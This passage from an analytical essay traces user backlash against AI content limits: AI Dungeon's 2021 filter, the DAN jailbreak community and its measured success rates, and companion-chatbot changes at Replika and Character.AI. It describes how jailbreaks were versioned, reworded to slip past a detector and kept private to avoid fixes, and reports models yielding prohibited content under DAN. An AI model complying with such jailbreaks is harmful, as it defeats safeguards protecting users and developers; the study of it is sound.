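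Utah Business first attributes the players' anger to the censorship itself and, a few paragraphs later, to the review of private stories. Both explanations may be right, at different moments. In one of the earliest complaints, written on the day of the test, a member of the game's Discord server granted that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content but objected that enforcement would widen over time. Latitude had given no notice and had not defined what it was blocking, so players had little reason to assume that the rule would stay narrow.

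After the blog post came out, privacy became the main complaint. TechSpot reproduces a 1 May tweet that lists five complaints: massive privacy violations, a broken filter, a model that still produced the prohibited material, little openness from the company, and doubt that any of this would protect a real person. A player called Mimi, who claimed to have written over a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed because Latitude would read private fiction. Another player, who had survived child sexual abuse and used the game to work through it, told Vice that the change was like learning of a hidden camera in the bedroom.

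These accounts come from people who chose to speak to journalists or post in public, and nobody surveyed the rest. Still, a later incident is consistent with what they said. In August 2022, long after the 2021 filter was gone, Latitude compromised its players' privacy again, this time by accident, when an outsider got into its storage. According to Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*, players' main concern was that the company had been keeping the text at all.

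Judging by the sequence of events, I think the unexplained blocks set off the revolt and the reading of private stories gave it most of its force.

The two are hard to separate, because each false positive could now lead to a stranger reading a private story or a user losing their account.

### Protest and departure

The game's score on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks as players attacked its ratings. Much of this was a deliberate campaign, so the drop is better evidence of how organised the anger was than of how many people shared it. The unofficial Discord server became so busy that its moderators effectively shut it for a while so they could sleep. Many people said on Twitter, Reddit and Discord that they had cancelled their subscriptions, but there are no figures to confirm this.

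Wired, Vice and Utah Business describe memes, screenshots, bad reviews and players leaving, but no organised effort to collect ways past the filter. Some players surely reworded a blocked line about a laptop, and screenshots of what the filter had missed would have helped anyone looking for gaps. But the community was mainly fighting the company, and players who could leave for a service without the filter had less reason to spend time defeating it.

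NovelAI was the best known of these services. Its founders had been writers and developers in the AI Dungeon community, according to Paige's *NovelAI* (2026). CoreWeave, which supplied their computing power, says they had a working prototype within two days of starting to work together. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord server grew from no members to over 6,000 in a few days, before there was anything to play. The open beta began on 16 June, and users could import their old stories.

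CoreWeave reported that NovelAI had more than 10,000 active subscribers and 40,000 registered users after about three months. According to OpenAI's website, AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day that spring. CoreWeave was advertising its own services, and its figures don't separate people who had left AI Dungeon from those who used both or had never played it. Still, 10,000 paying customers is a lot for a service that aggrieved users had built in weeks.

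NovelAI's main selling point addressed the privacy complaint. It encrypts each story in the user's browser before storing it, so its staff can't read stored stories. Parts of a story do reach its servers unencrypted while the model is writing, but Paige reports that the company doesn't log them. NovelAI's early storytelling model was weaker than GPT-3. It was built on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion in the largest version of GPT-3. But because GPT-J was openly available, no supplier could impose a content policy on NovelAI as OpenAI had on Latitude.

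Other players moved to HoloAI, another rival, or to KoboldAI, an open-source program that people can run on their own computers, where no company sees the text. OpenAI had found the prohibited stories by monitoring its own service, and it couldn't monitor any of these alternatives. It isn't known whether the people who wrote such stories were among those who left.

### The case for the filter

Few people defended the content Latitude was trying to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said some moderation decisions were difficult, "but not this one". Futurism described banning certain terms and reviewing flagged games as an easy and obvious step. Mimi and other angry players told Wired they understood the wish to police stories that other people could see.

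The usual objection to filtering, that a private story has no victim, is weaker here because players were publishing some of these stories and the model sometimes produced sexual scenes with children for people who hadn't asked for them. Screen Rant (2021) defended the measures as necessary partly because players were running into highly inappropriate material. A filter on the model's output protects those players, whatever one thinks about private fantasy.

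But neither fact justifies searching through someone's unpublished stories. The abuse survivor who spoke to Vice didn't feel Latitude had made the changes to protect people like them, and suspected the company wanted to shed its reputation for pornography. A filter that reacts to words about children and sex is also likely to block a survivor writing about their own abuse.

Latitude's haste is easier to defend than its silence. It had about 20 employees and relied on one supplier, OpenAI, which was demanding action on material that hardly anyone would want to be seen tolerating. Latitude might have lost the game if it had rolled out the filter slowly and carefully, but a notice to players would have taken only an afternoon. OpenAI may have contributed to the silence, since Latitude says that OpenAI insisted at the time on approving its communications.

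### From policing players to limiting the model

At the end of May, the players' fears about human readers came true. About 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at Taskup, a firm working for OpenAI's data-labelling vendor. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI get better at detecting sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but that information was never made public.

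Latitude delayed telling players about the leak, which it later called a mistake and blamed on legal advice and OpenAI's slow approval. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* notes that people often confuse this leak with the April flaw. As far as Latitude knows, only the researcher used the April flaw, and he says he deleted the stories. The excerpts leaked on 4chan came from the child-protection work.

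In August 2021 Latitude and OpenAI agreed that when a request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would answer it so the player could continue. Techdirt reports that this was expected to reduce wrongful flags and suspensions but make replies slower. Latitude ended the manual reading of stories that month. It later moved one of its models, Griffin, to a version of GPT-J, the open model NovelAI had used, and eventually stopped using OpenAI as its main supplier.

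Latitude now calls its policy the "Walls Approach". Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* says that the company never moderates unpublished single-player stories, and that nothing a player does in them can lead to a flag, suspension or ban. Latitude limits the model instead. The system generates several possible replies and delivers one that passes a filter against content promoting or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children. If none passes, the player gets a message explaining what happened and how to continue, and no human reviews the case. Published stories must still follow community rules.

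Latitude still tries to keep its model from producing the material, but no longer looks for people who request it in private. Ending that search matters little if the only purpose was to keep the material from being written, but it is a real loss if some of those people are a danger to children. Latitude reports that players now rarely have trouble with the filters, but does not say how often prohibited passages get through.

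The community stayed divided under the looser rules. NovelAI had its own subscribers and models by then, and it celebrated its third anniversary in June 2024.

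## DAN and the first forums around ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to avoid many sensitive subjects before releasing it on 30 November 2022, so its users never had the freedom that AI Dungeon's players had enjoyed for more than a year and revolted over losing. People started looking for ways past ChatGPT's refusals anyway, and within weeks one of them had written what became the best-known jailbreak.

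### Walker and DAN

A 22-year-old college student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider created DAN, a ChatGPT persona whose name stood for "Do Anything Now". He asked journalists to use only his first name, Walker. According to the Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), he began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it. He was inspired by a Reddit forum where people shared ways to make the chatbot act like a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl". His December 2022 post, "DAN is my new friend", rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied the trick and posted the results. As DAN, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's murder and gave an exact date and time when machines would become too clever to control.

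Walker gave two reasons for writing DAN. He told The Washington Post that he wanted to find the limit of what the chatbot would produce and to show that its restrictions weren't very strict. In *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), he said that other users had been making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot, while he wanted a neutral one. He also thought people had been running into restrictions on content "that probably shouldn't have been restricted".

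Curiosity about limits fits the rival account, while the complaint about overbroad restrictions fits the claim that refusals create opponents. But Walker said "some people" had run into such restrictions, and neither article mentions a refusal that had hindered him personally.

The people who wrote later versions gave a similar mix of reasons. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, said breaking things had a "fun side", especially for anyone who worked in computer security. A user called SessionGloomy, who made DAN 5.0, wanted to see whether the filters would fail and whether the post would be more popular than other DAN makers' posts. All the creators who spoke to Getahun had some criticism of OpenAI's filters but generally agreed that some filters should exist. Blunk thought OpenAI was right to take responsibility for its model but had become too restrictive.

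### Version numbers and fixes

Within days of Walker's post, some users found that DAN no longer worked. ChatGPT refused certain questions, including some about covid-19, even when answering as DAN. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps he had found, so they changed the prompt until it worked again and posted the new version with a number, like a software release. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates version 3.0 to 9 January 2023 and version 5.0, which went viral, to 4 February.

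Numbering the DAN versions turned a series of private experiments into a public contest. Forum readers could see that the last version had stopped working, that someone had revived it, and that whoever did so next could claim the next number. SessionGloomy's remark about other DAN makers' posts suggests that users were competing partly with each other.

OpenAI's response to DAN is harder to establish. The company declined to comment on it. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model every week, but users could only guess from the chatbot's behaviour whether an update was aimed at them. Because replies vary by chance, users may think OpenAI has blocked a prompt that fails twice in a row. If the prompt works after a small change, they may credit the change when simply retrying would have worked.

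Later tests suggest that for some months the fixes did less than users thought. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, 390 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited. They asked each question both alone and with jailbreaks that users had posted online.

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a widely shared jailbreak (average) | Answered with the most successful one |
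| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The success rate hardly changed between March and June but had fallen sharply by November. This suggests that posted jailbreaks could keep working for months. It doesn't prove that users imagined the early fixes, because DAN's first five versions came out before the March model. Shen and colleagues also tested the models OpenAI sold to developers, and the public website may have had extra filters.

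The figures in the first column are high partly because OpenAI's policies also covered political lobbying and legal advice, and the March model readily answered questions about those without any jailbreak. Jailbreaks made a much bigger difference for questions about illegal activity, raising the share it answered from 5% to 52%.

By November the model refused to work out 1 + 1 if the question came with one of the jailbreaks that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak itself. It would presumably also have blocked someone who used DAN only to get sillier jokes. Altered copies of the most effective old prompts still succeeded up to 86% of the time, so the safeguard mostly stopped people who copied a prompt unchanged. People who reworked a prompt could still get through and post the new version for others.

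OpenAI's public attitude was mixed. A spokesperson told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it could warn, suspend or ban users who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one jailbreaker's post and wrote that the company was considering paying people to find weak spots. AI companies later developed this idea into contests.

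OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to endorsing the claim that restrictions create jailbreakers. In *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, Pero quotes him recalling that he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone as a boy and thought it was cool. Altman then said that people were jailbreaking ChatGPT because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to give users enough control, and that they would have less need to as it solved that problem. If he was right, many jailbreakers would have wanted something specific that the chatbot wouldn't give them.

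### Interviews with the enthusiasts

Few of the people researchers interviewed that winter fit Altman's description. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, while Reddit users were working on the first versions of DAN. They used grounded theory, which meant building a theory of the new activity from what its participants told them. They began with the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, and asked each one to suggest others.

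This is a sensible way to study a practice without a settled name, but it finds visible enthusiasts and the people they know. It's likely to miss people who tried a jailbreak once and lost interest, people who used other people's prompts without posting, and anyone with something to hide. The 28 participants included professors, artists, students, employees of Microsoft and Google, and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, but only four agreed to take part.

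Some participants attacked language models for a living, but most did it in their own time. Most did it for fun, and many were also curious or worried about what the technology might do. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman didn't have AI under control. Others hoped it would lead to a job, or liked the attention. One participant, who had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, reported that about 100,000 people had seen the result.

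Inie and colleagues don't include annoyance at being refused among the motives in their final account. Some interviewees may have mentioned it, because the researchers' first labels for interview passages included "censorship", "unwanted safety" and "frustration". The researchers chose not to count how many people held each view, so there's no way to tell how common it was. Still, if refusals had driven these people, that would probably have been clear from hour-long interviews about why they did it.

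This is evidence against the claim for the people who were most visible at the start, but it is weak evidence about those who arrived later. Someone who copied DAN from Reddit after ChatGPT refused to help with a novel would probably not have been prominent enough for the researchers to contact.

Inie and colleagues define the activity as non-malicious, but their evidence for this is limited. They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to crimes. They also studied only people who shared their work openly, and treated that openness as part of what made the activity harmless. They called the activity "red teaming", which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission, but most participants had only OpenAI's general encouragement.

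Participants described a loose network across Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One thought the active group on Twitter was "maybe at most like a dozen people", who picked up each other's ideas in group chats. Most kept no orderly record of their prompts or the replies, and their shared knowledge consisted largely of screenshots. Some people collected these in blog posts and carefully credited whoever had found what. Even professional testers turned to Twitter for methods. Only one participant had received a negative comment about their posts, from someone who thought that publicity was turning jailbreaks into a new craze.

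Because everything was public, developers could read it too. Participants saw methods stop working from week to week, and the researchers attribute this partly to the community's openness. Some participants thought the fixes made the models worse for everyone. One complained of bland, evasive answers, and another joked that the models had an incurable "LinkedIn brain condition". If they were right, jailbreaking had led to worse answers for ordinary users within two months of ChatGPT's release. But these were impressions, and OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to jailbreaking to make its model cautious.

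### Jailbreak Chat

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, created Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums along with his own. Visitors could add more, try them out and vote on how well they worked. He also started a newsletter, which he told Metz had several thousand followers by April.

Voting on Albert's site made jailbreaks easier to use for people who had no interest in writing them. They could easily pick out the prompts that others had found most effective, whereas on Reddit they had to search through comments in which users argued about whether a prompt still worked.

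Albert compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a video game, but he also had a political purpose. In Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, he said the real danger was a future model whose values a company had settled in private, not GPT-4 swearing or giving bad advice on hacking. "Why does OpenAI get to determine what the model can and can't say?" he asked. Vice describes a wider community that saw itself as fighting OpenAI's growing secrecy, a common complaint because the company had published so little about how it built GPT-4.

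Albert objected to how OpenAI made its decisions more than to particular refusals. He wanted the company to publish its values and let the public comment on them, so better-worded refusals would have done little to satisfy him.

Others in the same community were closer to unpaid testers. Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, got past GPT-4's safeguards less than two days after its release. He wanted OpenAI to take outside testing more seriously and to pay people for reporting flaws. He was pleased when it later became harder to get hate speech about minorities with his method.

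Metz also describes someone using a jailbreak for a harmless purpose. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech professor who studies AI, wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. "It just didn't want to tell me," he said, so he used a jailbreak and got a prediction, which was wrong. Riedl had a professional interest in AI's weaknesses, but many people who only wanted a basketball tip may have done the same without anyone writing about it.

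Jailbreak Chat didn't stay active for long. Shen and colleagues found 79 prompts on it and no updates after May 2023.

### Counting accounts and prompts

To measure how many people were sharing jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites, and added two public datasets. Of the 15,140 prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They identified these mostly by the labels that users or sites had given the prompts. Three people who independently checked a sample of 400 agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

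The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts:

| How the account shared jailbreaks | Accounts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 632 | 79% |
| More than once, over 100 days or less | 143 | 18% |
| Over more than 100 days | 28 | 3% |

The 28 long-lasting accounts shared an average of nine jailbreaks each, or about 250 in all, nearly a fifth of the total. The busiest account refined and posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days. Accounts that posted only once together contributed more than these 28.

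Only a small minority of visitors posted jailbreaks. Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and the researchers could extract jailbreaks shared there by 183 accounts, or about one account for every 74 members. The rest may have included regular users of the prompts, idle readers, journalists and OpenAI staff.

Someone who posted only once may have gone on using jailbreaks, discussed them in comments, or opened a new account. An account that first posted in October 2023 also couldn't reach 100 days before the collection ended. These gaps probably make the core look smaller than it was. The jailbreaks collected from r/ChatGPT start in February 2023, so they leave out Walker's original post.

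Shen and colleagues also report finding 131 "jailbreak communities", which were groups of similar prompts. The people who posted them may never have met. The researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm then found clusters of prompts with many links between them. This method would group the prompts of strangers who copied the same version of DAN and separate very different prompts written by friends who met on Discord every night.

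About nine in ten of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, which an average of two accounts had shared over 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and lasted an average of 208 days. The earliest grew from Walker's DAN, and its prompts in the data run from 8 January to October 2023.

Jailbreak prompts in the large clusters succeeded 69% of the time on the March version of GPT-3.5, against 64% for a sample of prompts from outside them. The researchers suggest that some prompts spread widely because they worked. That may be part of the reason, but the difference is so small that a catchy name or a popular forum may have mattered as much.

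Clusters usually began on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. In principle, this gave OpenAI about three weeks to react before a jailbreak reached a wider audience. From September 2023, however, websites supplied about three quarters or more of each month's new jailbreaks, and some large clusters appeared on a single site, FlowGPT. Users there had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service that visitors could use without knowing what a jailbreak was.

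### What players learned and what criminals gained

Some researchers see early jailbreaking as a way of learning. ONeill (2025), in *F*ck Around and Find Out*, proposes that adversarial use can teach beginners how an opaque system works. She starts with the example of a student who sabotaged the training of a machine-learning robot to find out how it learned. She plans a workshop in which non-experts will jailbreak chatbots, but the paper is a work in progress and has no results.

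Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that jailbreakers belong to a tradition going back to people who hacked telephone networks in the 1950s. Most of what she saw was playful, though she thought people could use the same methods in less playful ways. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed joined in because he needed to understand the new models quickly to keep working in his field.

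Neither Pero nor Shen and colleagues trace a criminal's jailbreak back to a hobbyist's post, so their accounts don't establish the opposing view that the hobby supplied criminals. Pero reports a claim by the security company Check Point that would-be cybercriminals were using a fairly simple script to get round OpenAI's moderation and produce phishing messages and malware. If the script was that simple, its users might have written it themselves. Shen and colleagues mention that jailbreaks were turning up in underground services built on public chatbots.

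The hobbyists' jailbreaks also often produced useless results. SessionGloomy's later version, DAN Heavy, appeared to write malware, but Pero found that the output was nonsense. Criminals also had alternatives to jailbreaking. Dolly, a small model that anyone could download from April 2023, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without any jailbreak, though it was much less capable than GPT-4. There is little evidence that the forums of 2022 and 2023 caused serious harm. SessionGloomy said the real risk would come when someone jailbroke a much stronger model.

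Both views may be correct, because the person who learns from a jailbreak often isn't the one who misuses it. Writing one takes experimentation and some idea of how the model behaves, but people can copy one from a website without either. A student who experiments in private gets most of the educational benefit without giving anyone else a jailbreak to misuse. Publishing the jailbreak makes it available both to criminals and to the developers who could fix the flaw.

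### From play to opposition?

If sharing turns exploration into opposition, individual users should shift from one to the other over time. This is hard to check because even Walker and Albert, who each spoke to more than one journalist, gave their interviews within a few weeks. SessionGloomy's interviews were further apart and at first seem to show such a shift. In February 2023 he described DAN 5.0 as "just a fun task", but he later told Pero that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship by OpenAI".

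But in that later interview he also described it as entertainment for his downtime, almost a hobby. He had probably objected to the filters from the start, since every DAN creator who spoke to Getahun in February criticized them in some way. He seems to have held both attitudes throughout. Albert similarly compared jailbreaking to a video game and complained about OpenAI's secrecy in the same spring.

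Shen and colleagues' counts better fit the possibility that a small core persisted while most people posted once and moved on. The busiest account also moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard, which suggests an interest in beating safeguards generally. Someone who wanted one particular answer would have had less reason to keep producing jailbreaks for each new model. The counts don't show what the people behind the 28 lasting accounts wanted when they began, so the group may include people who had been angered by refusals as well as people who enjoyed the challenge.

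A more direct way to test whether restrictions lead more people to jailbreak chatbots would be to count the accounts that shared their first jailbreak in the weeks after each OpenAI update. Shen and colleagues don't report that count, but they do report that jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards. This could mean that existing jailbreakers were working harder, that new ones had joined, or both.

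By the middle of 2023, some Discord users had come to treat OpenAI as an opponent. One large cluster of prompts, aimed at getting unethical answers, took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the messages around it, the researchers found users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The previous winter, enthusiasts had posted their discoveries publicly, and some had wanted OpenAI to fix the flaws. There's no sign that these were the same people, so newcomers may have brought the secrecy.

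Secrecy also made practical sense for users who wanted their jailbreaks to last. OpenAI could read public forums, but it needed an invitation to join a private Discord server. These users therefore had a reason to leave the open forums well before Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in 2025.

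## Companion chatbots: Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT

When a version of DAN stopped working, its users could move on to another prompt or another chatbot. That is harder for people who use companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. These users are attached to one companion, often after months of conversation, and a new rule can change its behaviour overnight. Most of the people who protested against such changes seem to have wanted the chatbot to keep behaving as it had before, and to have had little interest in testing limits.

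### Replika and erotic role-play

Luka, an American startup, markets Replika as a companion that cares. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with it. Many of these relationships included erotic role-play, which users paid for.

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because it was concerned that Replika had no real age check and could harm children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, erotic role-play had stopped working in other countries too. *AI Gossip* (2025), a paper on the emotional harm chatbots can do, attributes the removal to concerns about exposing children to it. The Italian order didn't require Luka to take the feature away from adults. An age check would have addressed the concern about children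 but not the one about emotionally fragile adults, and removing the feature hurt some of those adults.

Most users found out when their companions began changing the subject whenever a conversation turned sexual. Replika's forum on Reddit filled with anger, grief and confusion, and its moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services.

Users can take a refusal as personal rejection when the chatbot plays their partner, even if the same words from a general assistant would only turn down a request. *AI Gossip* reports that users felt betrayed by their Replika as well as by the company. Politer wording made refusals somewhat less annoying in experiments, but it probably couldn't have removed that sense of betrayal.

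In late March, Luka restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before February. This was a sensible compromise if the aim was to calm the forum, because it gave the feature back to the people who had lost it. It did less for child safety, since an old account could belong to a minor as easily as a new one.

### How the update affected users

De Freitas and colleagues treated the update as a natural experiment, comparing what happened before and after an outside event changed conditions for many people at once. They attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion was no longer the same individual. They predicted that users who felt this would mourn as if they had lost a person and value the new version less than the old one. The results supported both predictions. Luka made more than one update, and the first seems to have affected users most.

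*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts the best-known result, in which posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts in Replika's Reddit forum.

A fivefold rise right after a sudden change is good evidence that the change upset people, but it is less clear how many it upset or how badly. Unhappy users had a new reason to post and happy ones may have gone quiet, so the share could rise faster than the number of people in distress. Reddit users are also probably more attached to Replika than people who open the app once a week.

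Replika users were attached to the chatbot before the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 posts that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. Some users felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to, and some had told it secrets they had told no one else. The researchers compared this dependence to what people experience in dysfunctional relationships.

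The grief supports the argument that Luka hurt its users by removing the feature so abruptly. It also supports the opposing argument that the product had already made users too dependent if they grieved over a software update, which is close to what the Italian regulator feared. Both arguments can be right, and together they favour changing such a product slowly, with notice and help for the people who rely on it.

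The research measured distress but didn't count attempts to get round the block. Forum users did discuss whether they could bring back their companion's old manner, but most of their posts expressed grief or anger at Luka. The sudden tightening turned users with no history of attacking safeguards into opponents, as the claim about refusals predicts. As with AI Dungeon, they mostly opposed the company.

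### Character.AI's filter

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Its users create characters, often from films, games and books, and publish them for others to talk to. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) puts their number at more than 10 million.

Character.AI blocked sexual content from early on, and its filter also interrupted romance and fictional violence. Users spent years petitioning for an adult setting and swapping advice on how to keep a scene going. Hobbyists trained Pygmalion, an open model for role-play, much as AI Dungeon's players had built NovelAI. Others moved to services with looser rules, such as Janitor AI and Chub. It isn't known how many left, but Character.AI still grew. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened one of several state lawsuits against the company, puts its monthly users at over 20 million.

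While adults complained that the filter was too strict, it was failing to protect children. Reporters at Futurism examined the site after the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in October 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that, without needing a jailbreak, they found many characters devoted to suicide. Some had biographies that claimed skill in suicide prevention, but the characters romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line.

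In December 2024 Character.AI, whose existing filter had already annoyed users, introduced a separate model for users under 18, with stricter filters on both their messages and the characters' replies. Some users complained that the characters had become too restricted and lost their personality. The company still faced lawsuits over what its characters had told children.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

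On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, though they could still make videos and stories with the characters. Fortune (2025) reported that until the cutoff they could chat for two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the company planned to identify minors with its own tool, which analyses users' chats and connected accounts.

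The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The earlier filters were meant to block dangerous content, so making them more accurate would have been an improvement. The regulators' question gave the restriction a different purpose. If the danger is a teenager's relationship with the chatbot, neither a better content filter nor a kinder refusal can remove it.

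Teenagers disagreed about whether their relationships with chatbots were the problem. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one account argued that a total ban was far too broad because sexual content wasn't the main attraction for many teenagers, who turned to the chatbots to feel better, to make things up or to cope when life was difficult. Another called for sensible limits for younger users and no sexual material. Character.AI gave its teenage users 27 days to adjust. Some teenagers who had used a chatbot to cope asked for time to adjust and for something to replace it.

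*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* recorded what teenagers did on the service before the ban. It drew on more than eight months in the service's official Discord community and analysed 2,236 posts by people aged 13 to 17. The researchers describe the results in Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* Of these teenagers, 59% had made their own characters. One had written a three-book saga with them, and others had "comfort bots", such as the fictional hero Percy Jackson, to talk to when they felt unwell. Teenagers who join a fan community and post in it are probably more creative than the average user, and less likely to post there about the kind of conversations that led to lawsuits.

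Many young users had a lot to give up. Sherwood News reports that Character.AI's younger users visited an average of 26 times a month for 18 minutes at a time, compared with 13 visits of about 6 minutes for ChatGPT. That is nearly eight hours a month on Character.AI and a little over one on ChatGPT.

### Did minors evade the rule, leave or stop?

Nobody seems to have published a count of Character.AI's under-18 users before and after the rule. The evidence from 2026 is indirect, and most of it is about evasion.

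In January, about six weeks after the rule took effect, Kentucky's attorney general alleged that it applied only to people who admitted to being under 18. He alleged that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate or by other known methods, and that Stories, a feature still open to minors, contained explicit romance and violence. These are claims by a party suing the company, and the introduction to the complaint gives no number of children. If the age tool worked as the company described, it should have caught some of those who lied.

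*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also describes the enforcement as weak. It reports "anecdotally" that young people still get in, and points to how many of them share characters and conversations on TikTok. But its fieldwork ran from July 2024 to March 2025, well before the rule, and a TikTok clip of a conversation doesn't show when the conversation took place.

Evading an age check takes far less skill than writing a jailbreak, and many children have done it. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, in which 32% of the children admitted getting past an age check within two months. The most common method was a false birthday (13%), followed by someone else's login (9%). The survey covered the internet in general, so it doesn't show how many children got past Character.AI's check. Teenagers attached to a character had a stronger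 reason to try than most, but Character.AI's tool may have been harder to fool than a form asking for a date of birth.

User numbers are slightly better evidence on whether users left. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports roughly 12 million active users in October 2026, 40% fewer than the 20 million in Kentucky's complaint. The drop is consistent with many teenagers leaving, but neither figure is broken down by age, and adults also had reasons to leave a struggling service. Kentucky also took its figure from a statistics website, and the two counts may define an active user differently.

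Teenagers who left Character.AI may have moved to chatbots that were just as easy to join and offered less help in an emergency. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned Character.AI and three rivals, Nomi, Chai and Chub, about their practices between July and September 2025. According to eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), none of the four had a robust age check. Nomi, Chai and Chub also didn't direct users to crisis support when they detected signs of self-harm in what users wrote.

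The regulator's questions led to changes. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026, and Chub withdrew from the country. Action against several services at once at least makes it harder for teenagers to avoid a rule by switching to another service, which a single company's ban can't do.

Some minors therefore probably evaded the rule and some left, but the proportions are unknown. Those who simply stopped are the least documented, because they had no reason to post about it and no company was counting them. They matter most for judging the rule, because if most teenagers stopped and were no worse off, it could be a success even if many of the rest evaded it.

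### What age checks cost everyone else

To identify users under 18, a provider has to assess its adult users too. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* that every form of age verification invades privacy. Some users agree. A petition on Change.org, *NetChoice, EFF, FFTF*, called for lawsuits against Character.AI, Roblox and Discord over their age checks, because collecting identity documents could expose people to a data breach. Its author wanted better safety features and parental controls instead.

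Ambrose (2026) takes a similar position in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls depend on a parent knowing about the app, and the families suing Character.AI describe conversations that went on for months.

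The privacy worry became more concrete in October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, the assets on offer included its training data and users' private conversations, and an auction was planned for 1 December. A coalition of state attorneys general asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it. The sale could give a stranger ownership of conversations in which users, including minors, had confided in a character.

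CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed its failure on legal expenses and the price of computing power and staff. The under-18 rule may also have contributed by driving away users, but the company didn't cite it.

### ChatGPT and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many people came to use ChatGPT as a companion, though OpenAI didn't design it as one. They did so particularly with GPT-4o, a model known for being warm and flattering. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. They described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and said GPT-5 was cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

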